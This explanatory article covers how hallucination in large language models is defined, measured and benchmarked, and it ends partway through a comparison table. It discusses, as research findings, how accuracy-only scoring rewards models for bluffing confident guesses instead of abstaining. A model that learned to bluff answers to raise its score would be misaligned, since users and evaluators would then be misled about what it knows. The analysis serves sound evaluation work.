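# Hallucination in large language models: how it is measured, what causes it, and whether training order changes its rate

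## What is a hallucination in a language model?

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, presents as fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, produced "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek produced "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange. The Production Guild of Great Britain uses those initials, but all three answers were wrong, and none contained a request for context or an "I don't know".

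*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier preprint by the same team (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), gives an even simpler example. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to give it only if known. The answers were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

### How a model comes to produce an answer

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it: p(w₁…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁). To write an answer, the software draws, or samples, a next token according to those probabilities, appends it and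 repeats. Unless the operator always takes the most probable token, this process involves chance, so asking for a person's birthday three times can produce three different dates.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that turn a context into probabilities. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the training program runs through a large body of text, compares the model's predictions with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, only examples of fluent writing for the model to fit.

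Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but has not been trained specifically to answer questions. All later training is called post-training and consists mainly of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Either method can teach a model to abstain, which means declining to answer. A response to a factual question can therefore be correct, wrong, or an abstention, and any hallucination rate depends heavily on how abstentions are counted.

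Training order is the sequence in which a model is trained on a fixed set of examples. The order is usually random, but a curriculum sets it by a rule, such as easy documents before hard ones. People also use "order" for the sequence of training stages. Moving encyclopedia articles to the end of pretraining changes only their place in the sequence. If the same facts are moved from pretraining to fine-tuning, their format, the number of repetitions and the size of the updates usually change too. The fluency-first hypothesis, which holds that models hallucinate because they learn to produce fluent language before they learn facts, is a claim about order. Evidence about stages does not automatically apply to order within pretraining.

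### Unfaithful to what?

Before "hallucination" came to mean factual error, researchers in computer vision used it favourably, for filling in plausible detail in a blurry image. Researchers in machine translation then used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence.

Most later work uses the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations that Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and called a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the article. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the article. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article had named him as a likely candidate's rival. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the article. One summary correctly dated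 the mayoral election to 2016, but the article never gave the year. Maynez and colleagues called this a factual hallucination and considered such additions acceptable when they improved a summary. However, more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample of 500 articles were wrong.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, extended the scheme to dialogue, translation and other tasks. They defined hallucinated text as "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They also distinguished faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. An accurate summary of a mistaken article is therefore faithful but not factual.

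When a user asks a chatbot for someone's birthday, though, there is no source article to check the answer against. Huang and colleagues judge such answers against real-world facts instead. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) sets out their taxonomy with examples. Factuality hallucinations either contradict known facts, such as naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, or invent things that nobody could verify, such as a Sarah Collins who reached Mars in 2022. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the answer's own logic.

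*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the training data as the reference instead, and objects that the other choice conflates hallucination with factuality. It defines an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data, and an intrinsic one as output inconsistent with the input. Suppose a model whose training text ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games the answer is out of date, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. A warm description of "Storyhouse", a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, is a hallucination because the model has failed to recognise a gap in its training data and filled it with overconfident claims. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also separates hallucination from factuality, and traces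 the distinction to Augenstein and colleagues (2024).

This definition has the advantage of needing no external standard of truth, but it is hard to apply because few developers publish their training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by building questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on.

Kalai and colleagues define hallucination more simply, as any confident, plausible falsehood. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) do not require even plausibility and define it as "false information that a language model outputs". Kalai and colleagues note in their preprint that others define hallucination as output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Their mathematical results hold for both definitions because the proofs assume error-free training text. Real training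 text contains errors, so in practice the two definitions can classify the same output differently.

The word "extrinsic" has no single definition, so counts of extrinsic hallucinations from two papers may cover different things. For Maynez and Ji, it means absent from the source document. For Bang, it means inconsistent with the training data. In the Kalai preprint, it covers contradiction of either the training data or external reality.

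### Attempts at one definition

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to fit the whole family into one formula. Every definition, they argue, already assumes a reference world W that fixes what is true, a view V of the part of that world available to the model, and a conflict policy P for cases where sources disagree. A truth function T then marks each claim c in the response to an input x as true, false or unknown. A response y, with its set of claims C(y), contains a hallucination exactly when

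T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

In their opening example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for his address answers that Holmes is fictional and has none. The answer is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if the reference is the real world.

This is helpful because whoever designs a test must name the reference. But the formula does not fully unify the definitions. Claims that a document neither supports nor contradicts are labelled "unknown", so many of what Maynez and colleagues call extrinsic hallucinations do not count as hallucinations unless the policy treats the document as complete. Liu and colleagues also want to reserve the word for a wrong internal picture of the world, and to exclude cases where training has rewarded confident answers despite uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues treat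 those cases as central. The formula cannot settle this disagreement because it applies to the output, where a bluff and a mistaken belief look the same.

Another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), defines hallucination probabilistically, with a threshold for what counts. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use confidence as the test, so they don't count an incorrect answer that openly expresses doubt as a hallucination. They audited papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination and uncertainty should be kept separate, but only 4 reported doing so in their own work.

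Kim and colleagues then sort the confident errors into two types by rephrasing the question, without adding hints, and varying the instructions and sampling settings. If any attempt gives a correct answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If every attempt gives a confident error, they call it a "confabulation". On two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, confabulations made up 36% of the questions that the models first got wrong. Adding one instruction that invited "I don't know" cut that share to 4%, while the share labelled as expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

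The weights were identical in both conditions, so this is mostly a change of label. Under the labelling rule, a question no longer counts as a hallucination if none of the repeated attempts is correct and at least one expresses doubt, even if the original answer was confident and false. A user who asked only once would still have received that false answer.

### One answer under several definitions

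Suppose a user gives a model a one-line document, "Barack Obama was president of the United States from 2009 to 2017", and asks for a short account based on it. The model's answer makes four claims, the last of which is that Obama was born in Kenya. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) uses this claim as an example of a falsehood that training text may contain, because conspiracy websites assert it.

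| Claim in the answer | Maynez, Ji: no support in the document | Bang: inconsistent with input or training data | Kalai: plausible falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama became president in 2009 (true, in the document) | No | No | No |
| He left office in 2015 (false, contradicts the document) | Yes, intrinsic | Yes, intrinsic | Yes |
| He won the 2009 Nobel Peace Prize (true, missing from the document) | Yes, extrinsic | Not extrinsic | No |
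| His birthplace was Kenya (false, copied from training text) | Yes, extrinsic | Not extrinsic | Yes |

The same answer contains three, one or two hallucinations, depending on the definition. The count in the middle column is debatable because Bang and colleagues describe "intrinsic" hallucination as including content that the input does not support. On a strict reading of the user's request, the last two claims would then count too. The formula of Liu and colleagues gives one hallucination if the reference world is the document and two if it is the real world. For Kim and colleagues, the count would depend on whether the model hedged and how it answered when asked again.

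### The word itself

Ji and colleagues defend borrowing the term from psychology. They argue that a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and that generated text can likewise seem grounded when it is not. Critics reply that a language model perceives nothing. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without regard for truth, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews the same objection, that the fault is indifference to truth rather than misperception. Others prefer "confabulation", which in medicine means a false account that fills a gap in memory without intent to deceive. That term fits the PGGB answers fairly well but fits a copied error poorly. In a study of researchers' preferences cited by Kim and colleagues, about 40% favoured "fabrication". Liu and colleagues think it unrealistic to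 replace "hallucination" because the word is so entrenched, and they are probably right.

### Why the definition matters for cause

The Kenya claim and the invented meanings of PGGB look like the same kind of failure to a user, but the difference between them matters to someone trying to prevent them. Ravichander and colleagues sort errors by whether the pretraining text contained the correct fact (Type A), a false or out-of-context version of it (Type B), or neither (Type C). They then searched public text collections for traces of particular errors. Of 29 non-existent software packages that Llama-3-70B had tried to import, 21 names appeared in C4, a large web collection, some of them as parts of other packages or as files local to somebody's project. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the correct one was often in the text. When they described meetings between historical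 figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely occurred in the same document. These traces are only suggestive, because Meta does not disclose Llama's training data and C4 is a stand-in for it. A matching string also does not prove that the model learned the error from it.

The remedy for an error copied from false text is better training text or a reliable source when the model answers. Training the model to abstain when uncertain may do little for these errors, because the model can assign a high probability to a falsehood that many pages repeat. When the model guesses about a fact it has not seen, there is no false text to remove, so it has to abstain or be given the fact. Bang and colleagues note that abstaining prevents the hallucination but adds no knowledge. Supplying facts does not always work either. In tests by Kim and colleagues, methods that drew on external knowledge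 corrected only about 20% of confabulations, and the other kinds of method corrected almost none.

Changing the training order leaves the same pages in the training set, so it cannot remove a conspiracy website or add an unpublished birthday. It might affect how well a model retains a fact that the text contains, or which of two conflicting pages influences the model more. It might also change how often the model abstains when the text lacks a fact, which would change the number of hallucinations without changing what the model has learned about the world.

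## How is a hallucination rate calculated?

In most tests of factual recall, a tester asks a model N questions with known answers and counts the correct answers (C), incorrect answers (I) and abstentions (A), so that C + I + A = N. Most of these tests treat every incorrect answer as a hallucination. They divide I by different numbers to get a rate, and the choice of denominator can reverse the ranking of two models.

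### Three denominators

The simplest rate is I/N, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. Kalai and colleagues use it on OpenAI's website, where "error rate" and "rate of hallucination" both refer to it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, they report that gpt-5-thinking-mini had a rate of 26% and abstained on 52% of questions, while the older o4-mini had a rate of 75% and abstained on 1%. The UK AI Security Institute's *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a public implementation of the test, also reports the share of questions answered incorrectly.

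The rate I/(C+I), where C and I are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, excludes abstentions and gives the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* and reported the complement of this rate, C/(C+I), as "correct given attempted".

The formula I/(I+A) divides the number of incorrect answers (I) by the total number of incorrect answers and abstentions (A), leaving out correct answers. Artificial Analysis uses this as the "hallucination rate" on its factual recall leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The leaderboard also has a category for partially correct answers (P), so its full formula is I/(I+P+A).

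Here are the three rates for two imaginary models that each answer 1,000 questions:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (C) | 900 | 300 |
| Incorrect (I) | 80 | 150 |
| Abstained (A) | 20 | 550 |
| I/N | 8% | 15% |
| I/(C+I) | 8.2% | 33.3% |
| I/(I+A) | 80% | 21.4% |

Model 1 gives about half as many false answers as model 2, but its I/(I+A) is almost four times as high. It missed only 100 questions, giving false answers to 80 and abstaining on 20. If its developers taught it the answers to those 20, its I/(I+A) would rise to 100% even though it would still make the same 80 errors.

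I/N is useful for estimating how many false answers to expect, and I/(C+I) for deciding whether to trust an answer already given. I/(I+A) is meant to show whether a model recognises the gaps in its knowledge, but it is hard to use for comparing models because each model fails its own set of questions. The 100 that model 1 failed may be much harder than the 700 that model 2 failed.

The ranking of real models also depends on the formula. In the SimpleQA results of Wei and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% of questions correctly and 19.6% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Haiku's hallucination rate is much lower than GPT-4o's on I/N (20% against 61%) and I/(I+A) (21% against 98%). Its rate is higher on I/(C+I) (79% against 61%) because it was usually wrong when it did answer.

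A reader can convert between the rates if the accuracy is also published. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5, against 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives I/N, which is 49% for GPT-5 and 22% for Haiku. Without partial answers, I/(C+I) is about 56% for GPT-5 and 58% for Haiku, so the gap between the models shrinks from 55 percentage points in the reported rates to about 2.

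The counts depend on the instructions given to the model. Jackson and colleagues tell the model to answer only if it is confident. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* uses a prompt that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. As abstentions approach zero, I/N and I/(C+I) converge, and I/(I+A) approaches 100% for any model that still makes mistakes.

The rate also depends on the grading rules. Wei and colleagues mark a wrong answer as incorrect even if the model hedges it, whereas *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, counts a hedged wrong answer as an error but not a hallucination. Sometimes a developer publishes too little for anyone to check its rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra omitted even the number of items in its internal hallucination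 test.

### Putting a price on a wrong answer

Another approach is to give each outcome a price. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, so the total is C − L × I. Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly. Its expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only if p − L(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to

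p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), so thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 need penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The September 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues states this formula correctly but misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. It proposes stating the threshold in the question's instructions so that the model can use it to decide whether to answer. With L = 0, the score is plain accuracy, and guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

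Jackson and colleagues set the penalty, L, to 1. Wei and colleagues discuss L = 9, at which none of the eight models they tested would have scored above zero. The penalty can also change how models rank. By their figures, GPT-4o scores higher than Claude 3 Haiku when L is below about 0.8 and lower when L is above that. In the imaginary example, model 1 scores higher at every penalty, although its I/(I+A) is far worse.

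A model that abstained from every question would score zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. All 36 attempted at least 42% of the questions.

SimpleQA's single-number score, the F-score, can reward guessing. It is the harmonic mean of C/N and C/(C+I), which simplifies to F = 2C/(N + C + I). Replacing an abstention with a guess that has probability p of being right adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the expected score whenever p > F/2. A model with an F-score of 30% can therefore raise its expected score with any guess that has more than a 15% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and credit Kalai with pointing it out.

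### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography or a medical explanation can be mostly right but wrong in a few places, so marking the whole text "incorrect" loses a lot of information. Evaluators usually split the text into claims and check each one. The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and taught at Oxford" contains four claims: her birthplace, her birth year, the prize and the teaching post. Only the last is false, so the hallucination rate is 25%.

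FActScore (Min et al., 2023) applied this method to biographies. A language model splits the biography into short "atomic" facts, software finds relevant passages in Wikipedia, and a second model call checks whether the passages support each fact. The score is the share of supported facts, and the unsupported share can serve as a hallucination rate.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, uses Google Search in place of Wikipedia. A model extracts claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, it runs five searches, using the results of each to write the next query, and then decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that SAFE uses only the search engine's snippets, so it can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table deep inside a PDF, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

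Their own pipeline reads the sources. They ask the tested model to cite a source for each factual claim, and then:

1. A language model extracts the claims that come with a citation.
2. A planning model searches the web for each claim, and stops when it judges the evidence sufficient or after five rounds.
3. Software downloads web pages and PDFs and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
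4. A judging model decides whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

One model, for instance, cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that do not change over time, so the claim failed even though the reference passed. Readers can easily miss this kind of error if they don't open the paper.

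The rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of extracted, verifiable claims. Like I/(C+I), it doesn't account for what the model leaves out, so a model's rate can improve when its answers contain less information. Fan and colleagues try to limit this by sampling five claims from each response. This makes long and short answers more comparable, but a model that produces only safe, well-known claims will still get a better rate than one that includes difficult details.

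For computer code, *HalluHard* counts whole responses rather than individual claims, because a search for a function defined elsewhere in the same response would find nothing and the function would wrongly be treated as made up. The two units can give very different figures. If each of 20 claims in a response has an independent 5% chance of being false, about 64% of responses will contain at least one falsehood. The overall average in *HalluHard* combines three claim-level rates with one response-level rate, so it is useful for ranking models but is not the probability of any particular event.

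Splitting a response into claims seems fairly reliable. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original response and 13 that readers could not understand without the surrounding text. *TriQua* (2026), a newer method that keeps qualifying details with each fact, reports qualifier misuse rates of 1.1% to 2.2%. Language models did the checking for those rates, and they classified the errors differently.

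Verification is harder to get right. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports in its error analysis that the system sometimes passed a claim with several parts when the evidence covered only some of them, and that it also accepted outdated evidence. Both mistakes make the measured hallucination rate too low.

### Scoring faithfulness to a document

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives separate scoring rules for faithfulness and factual correctness. An answer fails on faithfulness if any of its claims lacks support in the reference, such as a supplied document. It fails on factual correctness if any claim contradicts the reference or is both specific and false.

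In the earlier Obama example, three of the four claims fail the first rule and two fail the second, which gives claim-level rates of 75% and 50%. Both rates are 100% if we count whole answers instead of claims.

A common automatic method is natural language inference. A model receives the document as a premise and the claim as a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the document entails the claim. The tester counts the claim as unfaithful if this probability is below a chosen cut-off, often 0.5. Other systems ask a language model for a label. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a verifier that labels claims as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. Only "supported" counts in the answer's favour, so unverifiable claims are grouped with non-factual ones.

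The rate also depends on whether sentences or claims are counted. *Averaging Bias* (2026) splits human-labelled summary sentences from two datasets into claims and finds about five per sentence. One false detail makes the whole sentence unfaithful, but only about a fifth of its claims. A person who gives the sentence a single label may also overlook the false detail.

### What grader errors do to a rate

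People rarely grade every answer themselves. Most of these tests use another language model as the judge, and its mistakes go straight into the published rate. Let r be the true rate, f the share of acceptable answers that the judge wrongly flags, and m the share of hallucinations that it misses. The measured rate is then

r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f.

If 5% of acceptable answers are wrongly flagged (f) and 5% of hallucinations are missed (m), a true rate of 4% is measured as 8.6% and a true rate of 2% as 6.8%. Halving the number of hallucinations therefore lowers the measured rate by only about a fifth. False alarms matter most when hallucinations are rare, because most answers are then acceptable and any of them can be wrongly flagged.

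SimpleQA's quality check shows how grading mistakes and flawed questions can inflate a measured error rate. Wei and colleagues had a person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 answers wrong. When the researchers read those answers, they found that 15 were right, 28 exposed problems with the question or the reference answer, and only 13 were the person's own mistakes. The person's true error rate was therefore about 1.3%, not the measured 5.6%. The same grader had seemed very accurate in another check, where the researchers disagreed with only two of its 300 verdicts.

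Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, rebuilt the test with 1,000 questions. To find weak points in the grader, they ran it ten times on each response and read the responses it graded least consistently. Some were correct but included extra information, some gave an approximate number, such as 180 stars per hour when the reference was 200, and some amounted to soft refusals. Replacing exact numerical answers with acceptable ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% without any change to the model. Removing questions that all the leading models could answer then lowered the score to 55.6%.

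The largest grader errors come from a study by Valjakka and colleagues, who collected 900 answers from three small models, had a person label each one for factual correctness, and compared the labels with those of seven language-model judges. The judges' estimates of the hallucination rate ranged from 48 percentage points above the human rate to 38 points below it. The largest overestimate came from GPT-5.4, which flagged 99% of Mistral-7B's answers when asked about faithfulness, while the human labeler flagged 51%. When asked about factual correctness instead, GPT-5.4 exceeded the human rate by about 8 points.

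Much of the overestimate came from answers that included true details missing from the short reference answer. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the additional material from a set of answers, the share of acceptable answers wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A natural language inference model with the usual 0.5 cut-off overestimated the hallucination rate by 45 to 57 percentage points, more than the language-model judges did. This is expected, because a reference consisting of one name entails almost nothing.

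A judge model can even rank models in the wrong order. Human labels gave Gemma-2-9B the lowest hallucination rate (38%), followed by Llama-3-8B (45%) and Mistral-7B (51%). With Llama-3-8B as the judge and the factual-correctness prompt, the rates were 22%, 21% and 13% respectively, which reverses the order. A judge can also match the overall human rate while mislabeling individual answers. In one comparison of 300 answers, GPT-5-nano matched the human rate exactly because its 24 false alarms cancelled out its 24 misses.

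Human labels are a better standard, though people disagree too. Two annotators in the Valjakka study reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *HalluHard*, two people agreed on 92.5% of verdicts about whether a source supported a claim. The pipeline agreed with their consensus on 87.9%, and SAFE on 81.8%. These figures come from only about 120 claims, which took the annotators around ten hours. *ClinHallu* (2026), a medical test, reports 94.0% agreement between judge and humans on answer correctness, and 96.2% between two humans.

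Anyone comparing two versions of a model should check the judge against human labels for both. If a change in training order made a model's answers longer, a judge that flags unfamiliar details could report more hallucinations even though the number of false statements stayed the same.

### Checking answers against each other

A consistency check needs no answer key. The tester asks the same question several times with random sampling, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. One such measure is semantic entropy (Farquhar and colleagues, 2024). In its simple counting form, if a fraction qₖ of the answers falls into group k, the entropy is −Σ qₖ ln qₖ. The entropy is zero if all the answers fall into one group. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, so the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.1, the maximum for three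 answers.

A model that has learned a fact well should keep giving the same answer, whereas a guess is likely to change. Wei and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by asking each question 100 times. For every model they examined, the most frequent answer was more likely to be correct when it appeared more often. For o1-preview, the frequency roughly matched the chance of being correct. They needed the answer key to establish these results. To turn consistency into a hallucination rate, a tester has to choose a cut-off and needs known answers to count the errors on each side of it.

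Consistency checks can miss errors that a model repeats. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the right answer is 1. Ten identical answers of "2" would have had zero entropy, meaning no variation, just as ten correct answers would. The checks can also miss a popular falsehood that a model repeats from its training text. They can raise false alarms too, for example when software that matches exact strings treats "3 July" and "July 3" as different.

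A more consistent model is therefore not necessarily more truthful. If a new training order led DeepSeek-V3 to give the same wrong birthday three times instead of three different wrong birthdays, the entropy would fall from 1.1 to zero, but all three answers would still be hallucinations.

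## How often do current models hallucinate?

Published hallucination rates for recent models range from about 1% to more than 80%, mostly because the tests differ. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, a hard test of factual recall, four leading models of late 2026 answered about 2% to 17% of questions incorrectly. On HalluHard, which requires long answers with citations, every model tested in early 2026 had an average rate above 50% without web search, and the lowest rate with search was 30%.

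### Short questions answered from memory

AA-Omniscience v1.1 has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company that runs it, asks each model every question once, without giving it tools. GPT-5.6 Luna then grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partially correct or not attempted.

The original version had 6,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version in October. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, then added new questions and corrected some of the rest. Most models score lower as a result, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. The company has published a new sample of questions, which future models may train on. At launch, 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, differing by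 0.2 points on average. If later models do much better on the public questions, they have probably been trained on the answers.

The table gives results for four models. The words in brackets are reasoning settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones using the test's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

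| Model | Correct | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | ≈12% | ≈57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈65% | ≈17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | ≈5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | ≈2% | 4% |

The last column shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. GPT-6 Astra (max) also has a rate of 50%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Because of rounding, the 57% for Fable 5.2 could be off by about six points in either direction.

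Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, but it also gives more than twice as many wrong answers as Carbon. Carbon gives no full answer to about 37% of the questions, compared with about 9% for Fable. Readers who can look up missing answers may therefore prefer Carbon, though Fable may be better for getting as many correct answers as possible if they can check them.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters going by its name, has the third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 8%. A model that small cannot hold many of the facts being tested, so it presumably declines to answer most of the questions.

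The rate also depends on the reasoning setting. The leaderboard shows 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning and 11% at high reasoning. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions, but the leaderboard's rates are shares of the questions a model does not answer correctly, not of all questions. Voss says Carbon answers at least 45% of the questions correctly, so a rate of 4.2% would mean false answers to at most 2.3% of all questions. Voss also calls the model unreleased, although Google had opened it to the public on 10 November (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*).

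Results on the original version give a fairer view of change over time. In November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of its questions correctly and 49% incorrectly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, which means it answered about 24% of all questions incorrectly. The share of wrong answers therefore halved in under a year, while the published hallucination rate fell only from 81% to 73%. Fable 5.1 had a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor, Fable 5, at 63.6%, because it attempted more of the questions it could not answer. Its shares of correct and wrong answers both rose by about two percentage points, so its net score stayed level.

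### Long answers with citations

HalluHard starts from 950 questions: 250 on law, 250 on research papers, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming tasks. One legal question is whether a witness at a mechanic's assault trial may testify that the mechanic had said the night before that he planned to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Half of the research questions draw on papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half on papers with 5 to 30.

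After the model answers, a second language model generates a follow-up question from the conversation so far. This happens twice, so every conversation contains three answers. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues graded only 100 conversations each in law, research and medicine, but all 200 in programming.

Without web search, average rates in their February 2026 paper ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano. Larger and newer models in the same family usually did better. These models are now several releases old, so the figures say little about Fable 5.2 or GPT-6, but the effect of search is still instructive:

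| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by almost a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. Most of the improvement came in research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

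Without search, 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims on the research questions cited a work that did not exist as described. Another 45% or so cited a real work correctly, but the judge could not find the claimed content in it. With search, these shares fell to 7.0% and about 23%. Some claims in the second group may be true but cite the wrong source, so HalluHard's rate may be higher than the share of claims that are false.

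Fan and colleagues trace part of the remaining problem to PDFs. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results, so they had to describe papers they had not read in full. GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often, whereas Claude preferred encyclopedic pages, which it could read. This difference probably explains much of the gap in their hallucination rates on research questions, 52.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and 29.6% for Claude.

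### Summaries of a supplied document

Rates are usually much lower when the model is given the relevant text. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard of models that summarise supplied documents. An automatic judge called HHEM checks each summary for content that the document does not support. Voss gives the leaderboard's July 2026 rates as 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a Mistral model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

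The oldest and cheapest kind of model on that short list has the lowest of these rates. Summarising requires a model to stay close to the text, which is a different skill from knowing many facts, and a short, cautious summary makes few claims that could be wrong. The rates also depend on one automatic judge, whose false alarms could account for much of a figure as low as 3% or 7%.

Hallucination rates are harder to measure in professional work with documents. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of 120 legal tasks that Artificial Analysis runs, graders check each piece of work against the source documents and give no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This scoring rule suits a law firm choosing a model, but we can't derive a hallucination rate from the scores because a low score may reflect hallucinations or poor legal work.

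### Why one generation of models scores both 1% and 81%

OpenAI's GPT-5 models, released in August 2025, have results on enough tests to show how far the rate depends on the method.

| Test | Model | Web search | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | GPT-5 family | No | False claims in long answers | About 1% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking | Yes | Questions not answered correctly | 4.9% |
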